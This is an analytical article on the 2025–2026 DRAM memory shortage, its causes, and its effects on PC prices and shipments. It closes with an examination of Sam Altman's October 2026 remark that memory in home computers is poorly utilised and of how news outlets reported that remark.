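If expectations about OpenAI were keeping memory prices high, bad news about the company should have lowered them. Such news came in March 2026, when Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that Oracle and OpenAI had scrapped an expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The expansion would have added 600 megawatts, according to Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

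Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" three days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, Oracle said that two buildings at the site were already running and that a wider agreement with OpenAI for 4.5 gigawatts was on track. But the article notes that Oracle did not say whether it had dropped the expansion.

Later that month OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and The Telegraph linked the company's cost-cutting to a fall in memory prices. It quoted Francisco Jeronimo, an analyst at the market researcher IDC, who thought it was too early to say the fall would last, according to Catenaa. The Deep Dive paraphrased him as adding that prices would ease if OpenAI's contracts went unfulfilled and the company scaled back its investment.

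Some prices had fallen. DriversCloud's *At last, the first signs of a lull in the WILD market?* cites TrendForce figures showing that shop prices for memory fell 20% in the United States from the peaks of February and March, about 7% in Germany, and 25–30% in China for a popular 16-gigabyte module. PC Gamer's writers looked for cheaper kits and found little evidence of them.

Contract prices, by contrast, were stable at the end of March, according to PC Gamer's *Trendforce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen 'sharply'*, and then rose steeply in the second-quarter negotiations. TrendForce forecast a rise of 58–63% for the quarter, as TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* reported. A month after the Abilene news, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described makers' stocks as "at floor levels" and the largest cloud companies as buying aggressively whatever the price.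 Industry revenue grew 59.5% that quarter on only slightly higher shipments, so prices did rise steeply. By May, spot-market buyers were also bidding DDR5 up again, according to Electronics Media's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update*.

This counts against the idea that the shortage depended on OpenAI alone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had no effect. The cutback was only 600 megawatts, or 6% of the 10 gigawatts planned for Stargate, and OpenAI did not withdraw the letters of intent. Other companies were also ready to take its place, and memory makers lose no sales if another company builds the data centre. Bloomberg reported that Meta considered leasing the Abilene expansion site, with Nvidia's help. By the end of the month, Microsoft was taking on a Texas project that OpenAI hadn't wanted (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*).

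The dip in shop prices may have been a response to the news about OpenAI. But shops and module assemblers had restocked heavily in the first quarter, and TrendForce expected that buying to weaken as prices rose, which would have produced the same dip without the news. Since the two happened together, the prices alone don't show which caused the dip.

The letters concerned future production, so a collapse of OpenAI would mainly free capacity that the makers had not yet used, not release hundreds of thousands of memory modules as Kotaku expected. Other customers were already queuing for that capacity.

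### HBM and the return of the ordinary server

The memory makers' preferred explanation is that they moved wafers to HBM. This fits the start of the rise well, since TrendForce was already describing the effect in September 2025.

Demand for HBM explains the steepest part of the price rise less well. HBM's share of the world's DRAM wafers was due to rise by only four percentage points in 2026. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter show HBM revenue nearly doubling in a year, while revenue grew 500% for DDR memory and nearly 400% for the low-power types used in phones. HBM was therefore losing its share of the industry's revenue, which should not have happened if demand for it had been the main cause by then.

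Cloud companies had begun buying many general-purpose servers as well as racks of GPUs. These servers use plain DDR5 modules known as RDIMMs. TrendForce dates the broadening of demand to the end of 2025, when cloud companies began to order RDIMMs in every size, not only the largest. According to Evertiq, such orders were still the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026, after the North American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements and then sought more memory.

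Slow factory building made all of this worse by keeping supply from catching up with demand, though it doesn't explain why demand jumped. Deloitte says high demand kept prices up for 12 to 18 months in earlier cycles. It expects two to four unsettled years this time because advanced capacity now takes longer and costs more to build.

### Buying out of fear

Device makers added to the shortage by trying to protect themselves from it. When cloud companies accepted higher prices, other customers did the same to keep their allocations, and DRAMeXchange was still describing this pattern in June 2026. PC makers sold more computers than expected at the end of 2025, and their memory stocks then fell, even at companies with guaranteed supplies. According to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, PC makers were still buying heavily in October 2026, although they expected laptop sales to suffer,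 because they feared that 2027 would be worse.

Each of these decisions was sensible for the company that made it, and together they pushed the price up. But there is little evidence that companies hoarded large amounts of memory. In early 2026, PC makers as well as memory makers had low stocks, which suggests that companies were using much of what they bought. Orders may have overstated demand, though, because a buyer that expects to receive only half of what it orders has a reason to order double. Altman later warned that the industry might be counting some demand twice.

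### Whether the makers keep supply short on purpose

The three big makers all made a lot of money from the shortage, which raises the question of whether they arranged it. Burch quotes an industry consultant who called the makers' position "literally free money" and said, "No new factories, no new shipping, no new nothing." She also reports that Korean makers have been storing older machines that still work. In the past they sold such machines to cheaper producers, who used them to make more memory.

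Trade reports have since become bleaker. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported, citing Gerry Chen, general manager of the module assembler Team Group, that memory makers' long-term agreements with big customers were set to worsen the imbalance between supply and demand in 2027. Six weeks later, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that the makers were still restricting shipments. Industry sources told Han that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

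That last figure seems wrong for the whole world's supply, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as the makers add capacity. It makes more sense as a figure for the supply left to customers without long-term agreements, such as the module assemblers. If cloud companies get more memory and total output grows slowly, the rest of the market can easily lose a third of its supply.

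Most of this evidence concerns makers choosing the best-paying customers rather than withholding memory to raise the price. A maker that withheld memory would either leave production lines idle or pile up unsold chips. TrendForce found the makers' stocks close to empty from November 2025 to June 2026. The stored machines come closest to idle capacity, but Burch says the makers stored them because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached companies close to China. She doesn't show that the makers could have used it profitably themselves.

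The three companies have also behaved like rivals. In spring 2026 Samsung imposed its increases for phone memory all at once, while SK hynix started with smaller ones. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 33.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 24.9% in the second quarter of 2026, then recovered to 28.7% in the third, which is a large shift for a supposedly managed market. The makers could still be limiting supply without an agreement, if each remembers the slump of 2023, sees its rivals expanding carefully and does the same. Customers would suffer the same shortage. The makers' rising investment suggests that any such restraint has limits.

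### Supply in autumn 2026

By the time Altman made his remark about home computers, prices were rising much more slowly, but memory was no easier to get. According to TechRadar, Samsung had sold out of HBM for 2027, and SK hynix said its output of both HBM and ordinary DRAM was accounted for through 2029. SK hynix's statement is less firm than Samsung's because it includes volumes still under negotiation, and those deals could fall through.

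Kim Ki-tae, who heads HBM sales and marketing at SK hynix, told analysts, "Customers are requesting more than twice the volume we can supply." Their real need is probably lower, because they may have padded their requests.

TrendForce attributes the slowdown in price increases to price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers nearing the most they can pay. Neither cause involves memory becoming plentiful. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) also describes the strain on consumer electronics.

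TrendForce expects the contract price of conventional DRAM to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then end 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. Neither firm forecasts a fall in 2027, so PC makers waiting for cheaper memory will probably have to wait until at least 2028.

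A week after that forecast, TrendForce cut its estimate of the industry's 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported. That is still 69% more than in 2026, but more than half of the growth would occur even without further price rises or larger shipments in 2027. The estimate implies revenue of about $236 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and four quarters at that level would come to 39% more than the 2026 total. Higher HBM prices and larger shipments would account for much of the remaining growth.

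Forecasts differ for the years after 2027. SK hynix warned in early 2026 that the shortage could last until 2030, according to Williams in *AI memory squeeze could end in relief for RAM buyers*. Some investors fear a glut by 2028, when the main new factories are due. Prices may fall first for flash memory, which several of the same companies make. TrendForce already sees more supply than demand for flash and expects contract prices to start falling in the first half of 2027.

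## What the shortage did to home computers by autumn 2026

Between late November 2025 and November 2026, the lowest reported price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, usually a pair of 16-gigabyte modules and a common choice for a gaming PC, rose to about two and a half times what it had been. The cheapest kit in Wccftech's *DDR5 32 GB Memory Kit Drops Below $200* (2025) cost $197 with a discount code. A year later the cheapest cost about $485, according to BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026).

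That understates the full rise, because memory was already expensive in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price index 2026* lists lows, apparently from before the shortage, of $68 to $87 for several 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits. The $485 price is between five and a half and seven times those lows. The contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about fivefold, so shoppers faced a slightly larger increase than the big buyers.

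Shop prices eased slightly in spring 2026, when HotHardware's *DDR5 Memory Prices Are Finally Moving In The Right Direction* recommended 32-gigabyte kits at $380 and $400. It attributed the easing partly to people realising that OpenAI wouldn't buy 40% of the world's DRAM after all, and partly to new Google and Nvidia techniques that let AI models run with less memory. By early June the cheapest 32-gigabyte kit cost $374.97, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum*. Around the start of September, Tom's Hardware's *This 32GB DDR5 RAM kit is now the cheapest on sale* presented a price just under $400 as good news.

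Shop prices barely moved between spring and September, while contract prices rose by more than half in the second quarter alone. The most likely reason is that shop prices had risen too far in the winter and contract prices were catching up. Shop prices then rose again, by about 23% between September and November.

Black Friday did little to lower memory prices. BottleneckPC rechecked its list on 19 November and found most prices within a few dollars of their level nine days earlier. Five days later, TechRadar's *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now* (Clark, 2026) listed six 32-gigabyte kits for under $500 as deals. On the same day, *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we’ve found* (Roach, 2026) advertised savings of up to $110, which is more than a whole kit had cost at its lowest price. BottleneckPC earns commission on sales, so it has a financial interest in advising readers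 not to wait for a better price, but its prices agree with TechRadar's.

Buying older DDR4 memory helps only people whose computers take it, since it doesn't fit a DDR5 motherboard. DDR4 has also become expensive. Tom's Hardware found 32-gigabyte kits commonly selling for $60 to $90 in October 2025 and for $150 to $180 in January 2026. By November, the DDR4 memory BottleneckPC recommended cost $130 for only 16 gigabytes.

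### From the price of memory to the price of a PC

Most people buy memory as one part of a complete computer. At Counterpoint's average prices, the chips for 16 gigabytes cost $243 in summer 2026, up from about $54 a year earlier. The table applies that increase to a laptop that sold for $800 in 2025, assuming that its parts cost $600 and that only the memory became more expensive.

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
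|---|---|---|
| Chips for 16 GB of memory | $54 | $243 |
| All other parts | $546 | $546 |
| Total cost of parts | $600 | $789 |
| Memory's share of the parts | 9% | 31% |
| Price if maker and shop still add $200 | $800 | $989 |
| Price if they keep the same percentage margin | $800 | $1,052 |

The laptop's price rises by 24% if the companies pass on only the extra cost, and by 32% if they keep the same percentage margin. The example uses an average memory price and leaves out storage, which has also become more expensive.

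IDC forecast a smaller rise, of 18.3%, in the average selling price of a PC in 2026. That figure covers the whole year, including months when manufacturers were still using memory they had bought earlier. Some models went up much more, such as Microsoft's flagship Surface PCs, which cost $500 more, according to Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*.

Manufacturers can hold the price down by fitting less memory. In the example, a laptop with 8 gigabytes would need $122 worth of chips and sell for about $868 with the same $200 added. The buyer would get half the memory and still pay $68 more than in 2025. In *PC shipments could drop 20% by year's end*, Jacobs describes the result as more expensive PCs with less RAM and says the shortage is making manufacturers rethink their designs. IDC (2026) reports that manufacturers are also struggling to keep a full range of models on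 sale.

Makers of games consoles can't do the same. Developers write games for a fixed amount of memory, so the games would not run properly on a console with less. When memory prices rise, the console maker has to raise its price or earn less on each machine. The memory in a PC had meanwhile become a bigger purchase than a console, and Wccftech was already describing RAM as "costing more than consoles" in a November 2025 headline.

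### Fewer PCs, and more money spent on them

IDC's figures show that PC sales held up at first, as buyers rushed to get ahead of the price rises, and then slumped.

| Quarter | PCs shipped worldwide | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 76.4 million | +9.6% |
| Q1 2026 | Not given | +3% |
| Q2 2026 | 68.2 million, later revised to about 69 million | −4.9%, later revised to −3.8% |
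| Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Q4 2026 (June forecast) | About 61 million | −20% |

The first row comes from *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). The third-quarter figures and the revised percentage come from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). The revised second-quarter total and the fourth-quarter number are calculated from IDC's percentages. The fall in PC shipments was the worst IDC has recorded for a third quarter, and Lenovo, Dell and HP each shipped over 20% fewer machines, according to a PCMag report quoted in Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026).

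Other firms found similar declines. Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, reported that Gartner's count fell by nearly a quarter. IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026) gives a fall of 22.4%, to 55.4 million, which is probably the same estimate. The firms' totals differ by seven million because they don't all count the same machines, but their rates of decline are close. Counterpoint's estimate of a 4% fall in the second quarter also matches IDC's.

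Shipments count the PCs that manufacturers send to shops and distributors. Those businesses had filled their warehouses early in the year, before prices went up, and in the third quarter they were selling that stock instead of ordering more. The 20% drop in shipments that summer therefore does not mean that 20% fewer people bought a PC. Over the first three quarters of 2026, shipments fell by 7% to 8%, which is a better measure of the damage so far.

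Computer sales would probably have dropped somewhat in 2026 even with cheap memory, because temporary factors had raised them the year before. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in autumn 2025, which led many people to replace old computers, and worries about American tariffs had made manufacturers ship early.

In June, IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall 11.3% in 2026. Together with its price forecast, this means customers would spend about 5% more in total for 11% fewer computers. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) noted in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* that this had already begun in the second quarter, when revenue rose while shipments fell. IDC did not expect real relief before the end of 2027, and a month later it expected the shortage to last until early 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Global PC shipments fall 4.9 percent as memory shortages push prices higher*.

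In October IDC thought overstocked shops might offer some promotions, but that prices would stay well above those of a year before. It also warned that a weakening economy could reduce demand further into 2027.

### Intel's warning of 29 October

Intel, which makes the processors in many PCs, reported its results on the day Altman's interview came out. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said customers had in recent weeks begun "signaling a PC slowdown based on the memory prices and availability". Tan added that the correction had sped up over the previous two months as PC makers cut their stocks to match weaker sales.

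Intel's PC revenue had fallen only 5% from a year earlier, to $8.1 billion. But the company expected it to drop 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, and its finance chief, David Zinsner, said the slowdown would continue "at least through the first half of next year", according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026). Intel's shares fell more than 20% in late trading, according to *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026).

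*Intel Earnings* (Colello, 2026) gives the company's longer forecast that PC unit sales will fall 12% in 2026, with a 20% drop in the second half, and another 10% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, worldwide PC sales will be about 21% lower in 2027 than in 2025.

Intel's account of the PC market matches what IDC and Gartner had published three weeks earlier. Intel did have a reason to blame something outside its control, because its results were disappointing and it had problems of its own. An explosion at its factory in Israel had killed two workers and stopped production, and the company could not make enough server processors to meet demand. But those problems mostly affected its server business.

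In the same results, Intel reported that data-centre revenue rose 78%, to $7.3 billion. The AI boom was therefore giving Intel its fastest-growing customers while making PCs harder to sell.

### Why Micron closed Crucial

Micron had already chosen between the two kinds of customer by 3 December 2025, when it announced that it would stop selling memory and storage under its consumer brand, Crucial (Micron, 2025). It would keep supplying shops until February 2026 and honour warranties after that.

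Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said in the announcement that data centres had caused a surge in demand and that the company was leaving the consumer business "to improve supply and support for our larger ...". According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot*, the freed capacity would go to HBM, server memory modules and solid-state drives for businesses.

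With stocks so low, every chip Micron put into a Crucial module was one it could not deliver to a cloud company. A large customer orders in bulk for years ahead, whereas a shop brand needs packaging, marketing and support for many small sales. Sadana did not say that Crucial was losing money, and it probably wasn't, because memory prices were rising so fast.

No one has shown that OpenAI had a direct part in this. Its letters of intent were with Micron's rivals, and Sadana's explanation was about data centres in general.

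The closure removed a well-known brand from shops, but Micron can still sell chips to the companies that build PCs. Shoppers who want to upgrade now depend more on module assemblers such as Corsair, Team Group and Patriot, which are among the last customers to get chips.

### The fear of having to rent a computer

Some PC enthusiasts, and some of the journalists who write for them, fear that these changes are the start of a lasting shift in which ordinary people can no longer afford a capable computer and have to rent computing power instead. Customers would pay a monthly fee for a data centre to do the computing, and a cheap device at home would show the picture. The data centre's owner could then raise the fee, restrict what customers did or end the service.

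They have evidence for this. Micron has said it put data centres ahead of consumers. Manufacturers are charging more for PCs with less memory, and IDC thinks prices are unlikely to return to their 2025 level even once factories can produce more. Cloud companies also stand to gain twice from buying memory, because it makes home computers more expensive and equips the data centres they rent out.

All of this could happen without a plan, though, because data centres pay more for memory. The memory makers also have no obvious reason to want the home market gone, since they could still sell to it if AI spending collapsed.

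Customers' behavior during the shortage also counts against the fear. When they expected prices to rise, they rushed to buy computers of their own, and manufacturers shipped more than 60 million even in the very weak third quarter. Apple's MacBook Neo did well, and AppleInsider's *MacBook Neo is the sole bright spot* described it as putting new pressure on rival PC makers. Many of the people who didn't buy presumably kept their old computers longer. Showing a move to renting would require figures on people who gave up PCs and subscribed to remote ones, which falling PC sales don't provide.

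Renting a remote computer doesn't avoid the shortage either, because that computer also needs memory and its operator has to recover the cost from customers. The operator can spread the cost by letting several people use the same hardware at different times, but this saves less when everyone wants to play games on the same evening. Customers also still need a screen, a device and a good internet connection.

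The fear is most realistic for people who need a lot of memory only occasionally. BottleneckPC's 64-gigabyte kit alone cost $1,000 in November 2026. Someone who edits large videos or runs AI models at home for a few hours a week might well find it cheaper to rent. Email, schoolwork and browsing need far less memory, and a subscription would have to be very cheap to compete with an ordinary laptop that lasts five years or more.

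## 29 October 2026: what Altman said about memory in home computers

Altman made the remark over beers with John Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe and hosts *Cheeky Pint*. Most of the conversation was about subjects other than home computers. The summary above the transcript, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), lists security flaws in the programming language PHP, mathematics, robotics and personal AI agents, but not memory. The memory passage comes about 29 minutes in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, which is roughly four minutes into the part Cheeky Pint labels "Compute".

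### The passage in order

Collison had asked about chip prices, and Altman began with memory makers' past losses. He then turned to local inference, or running an AI model on one's own computer instead of in a data centre. White (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its “terrible to have everybody have a*, quotes him as saying, "A lot of people want local inference." Altman said these people assume that running open-source models at home solves the problem, because they won't need "all the stuff" in the data centre.

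Altman then said that "from a global allocation perspective" it was "quite terrible" for everybody to have some of the world's limited DRAM "sitting in their own computer and being used 5% of the time". This remark made the headlines. He added that when supply is so tight, "you want maximum utilization in a cloud", but that many people's intuition "is the opposite of that".

Altman was talking about memory for running AI models at home. In the passage the press quoted, he didn't mention gaming or other uses of a PC. The sentence is easy to misread on its own because "everybody" and "their own computer" seem to cover every PC in the world. Tom's Hardware understood him to include computers people already owned as well as ones they wanted to build.

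Altman didn't mention OpenAI's own memory supply in the quoted passage either. White made the comparison by putting the 40% figure next to the quotation. Altman did discuss OpenAI's Jalapeño processor. He argued that "we all have a shared interest" in what AI might do for chip design, since the world's capacity to make chips is limited. He said AI might find major efficiency gains or invent something as important as the transistor. He later said that memory supply has to rise, so he wasn't presenting shared memory as a complete answer to the shortage.

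About twenty minutes before the memory passage, Altman had criticised his own industry for failing to explain why the benefits of AI were worth the risks. He said that many people hear about a future in which they will have no job and "no ability to have control, or choice, or freedom". His remark about memory touched on the same worry, because someone who runs a model at home doesn't depend on a company like OpenAI for it.

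### How much memory sharing could save

Altman's argument is about utilisation, the share of time that hardware does useful work. Suppose twenty households each have a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and use all of it for AI 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day.

Memory in the PCs: 20 × 32 GB = 640 GB

Memory in use at an average moment: 640 GB × 0.05 = 32 GB

Shared memory needed at 60% utilisation: 32 GB ÷ 0.60 = 53 GB

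The 60% utilisation figure is an assumption. Demand rises and falls during the day, so a data centre can't keep all its memory in use. At 60%, households that share memory need only a twelfth as much, and the saving would disappear only if the data centre's utilisation fell to 5%.

Sharing works badly for a group as small as twenty, though. The 53 gigabytes can serve only one household at a time. If the households choose their times independently, two or more will want the memory at once about 26% of the time. With 2,000 households and a hundred times as much memory, the system could serve 166 households at once, and on average only 100 would want it. They would almost never have to wait.

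In practice people don't choose their times independently. If all twenty households fit their 72 minutes into the same six hours of the evening, average demand in those hours is four times as high, and they need at least 128 gigabytes, which is still only a fifth of what the PCs contain. A large provider can also serve offices during the day and customers in other time zones at night.

Servers also need less memory per user, which the example leaves out. Each PC has to hold its own copy of the model, but a server can answer many people's questions with one copy and needs extra memory only for each conversation.

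However, 机器之心's *奥特曼：PC上装内存太浪费，最好留给AI数据中心* (2026) points out that AI accelerators and ordinary PCs use different memory. If each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the wafers used for 53 gigabytes of HBM could have produced 160 gigabytes for PCs. The saving would then be fourfold instead of twelvefold.

| Share of the time each PC runs AI | Shared memory needed | DDR5 the same wafers could produce, if the shared memory is HBM |
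|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 GB | 160 GB |
| 10% | 107 GB | 320 GB |
| 20% | 213 GB | 640 GB |
| 60% | 640 GB | 1,920 GB |

If servers used only HBM, sharing would stop saving wafers once people used their PCs for AI 20% of the time, or nearly five hours a day. Few people chat with a model for that long, but someone who leaves an AI agent working overnight could easily exceed it. Servers use both HBM and DDR5, so the actual threshold is between 20% and 60%. At 5%, Altman's conclusion holds with either type of memory, provided people bought their PC memory only for AI.

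### Where the 5% came from

Altman did not explain how he measured the 5%, as EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026) noted, and he may have meant it as a rough guess. It amounts to 8.4 hours a week, which is plausible for someone who runs AI models at home as a hobby but probably too high for someone who tries one occasionally.

The 5% figure looks low as an estimate of total PC use. Someone who plays games for 20 hours a week uses the computer for 12% of the week, and someone who works on it for 40 hours uses it for 24%. The computer needs memory during all of those hours, whatever program is running.

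Duncan Robertson disputed the figure on behalf of PC gamers in a GamesRadar+ opinion piece of 2 November, *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the*. He joked that Altman wouldn't have had much success building gaming PCs if he had put RAM in only 5% of them. Robertson also thought the claim showed how little AI companies understood their effect on the home computer market.

Robertson was right that games need memory, but Altman hadn't been talking about games. Robertson conceded that Altman probably didn't mean people who actively play them, and guessed that he meant old or idle computers whose memory data centres could use. Given what Altman had just said about local inference, he was more likely estimating how often people would run an AI model at home.

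Robertson's objection was about the wrong kind of use, and a higher figure would not by itself reverse the argument anyway. At 12%, sharing would still save wafers, though with HBM the saving would be less than twofold. The stronger objection is that gamers already have their memory for another purpose.

### Memory that people would own anyway

All the programs on a PC share its memory. If someone already needs a PC with 32 gigabytes for games or video editing, also running a model on it doesn't require any more. Moving the model to a data centre wouldn't reduce the memory the PC needs, but it would increase what the data centre needs.

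The table compares the total memory needed for the same twenty households in three cases, again assuming 53 gigabytes of shared memory for AI.

| What each household needs without AI | Total with AI at home | Total with AI in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| No PC memory at all | 640 GB | 53 GB |
| 16 GB | 640 GB | 373 GB |
| 32 GB | 640 GB | 693 GB |

Altman's twelvefold saving applies only to the top row, where people buy the whole machine for AI. Most buyers are closer to the other two rows. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to buy a lot of extra memory for a model that will seldom be used, but a weak reason not to run a small model on a computer people already have.

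The extra memory people buy for local AI is also unlikely to have caused much of the shortage. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 a gigabit, the DRAM industry's revenue of $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to about 12.7 billion gigabytes of memory. Manufacturers shipped 62.7 million PCs that quarter. If one buyer in twenty had added 32 gigabytes to run AI models, the additions would have totaled about 100 million gigabytes, or 0.8% of that memory.

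Altman could reply that he was talking about "everybody", and about a future that supporters of local AI say they want. If every PC buyer that quarter had added 32 gigabytes, they would have used about 2 billion gigabytes, or 16% of the total. With new factories still a year or more away, the industry could have supplied that only by taking memory from other buyers. So local AI would be a serious drain on memory if everyone used it, though it probably isn't one yet.

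### Whether busier memory is more valuable memory

*Altman談DRAM短缺，主張以雲端提高記憶體利用率* (林, 2026) summarises a different objection from Andrew Freedman of Tom's Hardware, who says Altman assumes that memory running constantly in an AI data centre is worth more than memory people use for spreadsheets, browsing, games or occasional local AI. 机器之心 adds that part of Altman's argument also depends on data-centre construction not slowing down. If demand for AI fell, the shared memory would be idle too.

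Utilisation measures how heavily memory is used, not how much good that use does. A server that generates spam all day has very high utilisation. A family's only laptop may be off for most of the day and still matter a great deal when a child has homework to finish.

The best reply is that prices already measure value, roughly, and cloud companies will pay more for memory than PC buyers will. But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A student who can't afford a $485 memory kit doesn't necessarily need it less than a cloud company does. As 机器之心 says, the customer with the larger order usually decides where the memory goes.

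### What people want from local AI

People often run models at home for reasons other than efficiency. Their questions and documents stay on their machine, which matters to someone working with medical notes or a client's contracts. The model also works without an internet connection, and no company can withdraw it, change it or raise its price.

Cloud providers can offer some of this by promising not to store or train on a customer's data, and a contract can give a business some recourse if they break that promise. But the customer still has to trust them, and a cloud service doesn't work offline. A large saving in memory is irrelevant to people who need these things.

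The memory limits of home computers support Altman's more modest claim, reported by EconoTimes, that local open-source AI would not remove the need for data centres. If a model stores each of its numbers in half a byte, a common way of shrinking models for home use, 30 billion numbers take up 15 gigabytes. That nearly fills the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop before the operating system or any other program has loaded. A larger model won't fit, so people who want the most capable models will still need a data centre.

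The two can also work together. A small model at home can handle private or simple tasks with memory the owner already has, and send difficult ones to a larger model in a data centre. That would use less data-centre memory than sending every task there, and less home memory than running the largest models on a PC.

### What OpenAI stands to gain

机器之心 described Altman's remark as a defence of his own business model, pointing out that OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models that run in large data centres. In a joint interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Altman said, "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin" (quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*). Someone who runs an open-source model at home buys less of that compute. OpenAI also needs a lot of memory for its data centres, so it would benefit if other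 people bought less of it.

None of this makes the arithmetic wrong. People need less hardware in total when they share what they seldom use, and a university with no AI products to sell could make the same argument for a shared computing centre. Altman's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the claims nobody can check, especially the 5% figure, and to notice what he left out, such as the memory people would own anyway.

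In the same interview with Brockman, Altman said that OpenAI's business could keep growing "because the demand is just unlimited". If he is right, AI companies would use any memory that households did without to run more AI, and PCs would not get any cheaper.

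## From 30 October 2026: how news outlets linked the remark to prices and to the 40% figure

X users attacked the remark on 29 October, the day the podcast came out. The next day, Jez Corden quoted three of their posts in Windows Central's *You don't hate him enough*. One user wrote that the "dude who caused the DRAM shortage" was now scolding people for "hoarding memory inside their own laptops". Another asked whether they should rent a lawn mower from OpenAI, since they used their own only once a week. A third took Altman to mean that people had no right to own their property.

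Over the following days, journalists similarly wrote that OpenAI had helped cause the shortage, that Altman wanted consumers' memory, or that home computers were at risk. Some supported these claims with facts about the memory market, but several added little to the quotation except a joke or an insult.

### Where the outlets got the quotation

Many of the articles trace back to Andrew Freedman's 30 October report for Tom's Hardware. Corden relied on it, as did Sozinov in *Quite terrible* for the laptop review site Notebookcheck. Three days later, in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* for OSnews, a site about operating systems, Holwerda (2026) copied the quotation from Freedman's report. In TechRadar's *'He can pry it from my cold, dead hands'* of 31 October, David Nield instead credited the games site IGN. White's article on the games site FRVR linked to the recording.

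Tom's Hardware, TechRadar, Windows Central and GamesRadar+ also belong to the same publisher, Future. TechRadar alone ran pieces on Altman and memory on 31 October and on 2, 3 and 6 November. A reader following the story across these sites could easily have thought many separate newsrooms had looked into it.

The transcriptions differ on whether Altman qualified his figure with "maybe". Two smaller outlets include the word. popculturenews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls RAM in personal computers a ‘terrible’ allocation* (2026) quotes him as saying that people use the memory "maybe 5% of the time". So does Smalls's (2026) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Think It’s “Terrible” For Gaming PCs To Have*, a Hip-Hop Wired article that also ran on a radio station's website. White, Corden, Sozinov and Holwerda all give the figure without "maybe".

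Both of the smaller outlets also kept a stray "Like" at the start of the next sentence, which suggests they used a more literal transcript. If so, Altman offered the 5% as a guess rather than a measurement.

### How the reports compare

Two of the pieces had joke headlines. The technology site Engadget published *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM* (Moon, 2026) on 31 October, and TechRadar published Benedict Collins's *Is Sam Altman going to break into my house* on 2 November.

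| Outlet and date | Headline claim | Local inference mentioned? | How the price rise or shortage comes in | 40% figure, and the verb | Source for the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRVR (White), 30 October | "Terrible" for everybody to have DRAM instead of data centres | Yes | AI data centres are "buying up" memory | Yes: "allowed to buy up" | The podcast |
| Tom's Hardware, 30 October | "Quite terrible" for your PC to have RAM | Yes | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | The podcast |
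| Windows Central, 30 October | "Terrible" that your PC or Xbox has RAM that AI could use | Not beside the quotation | Supply is short because of "Altman and his ilk" | Not beside the quotation | Tom's Hardware |
| Notebookcheck (Sozinov), 30 October | PCs "waste" limited DRAM | Yes | Makers put data centres first, which raises PC prices | No | The podcast, via Tom's Hardware |
| popculturenews, 30 October | RAM in PCs is a "terrible" allocation | Yes | AI demand, with figures on prices and stocks | No | The podcast |
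| EconoTimes, 30 October | Altman wants fuller use of cloud memory | Yes | Only as a cost of AI servers | No | None named |
| TechRadar, 31 October | "Quite terrible" that you're using RAM | Not in the opening | OpenAI is "one of the companies responsible" for the shortage | Not in the opening | The podcast, via IGN |
| Engadget (Moon), 31 October | Altman is upset at you for "hoarding" RAM | Not in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary | "An interview" |
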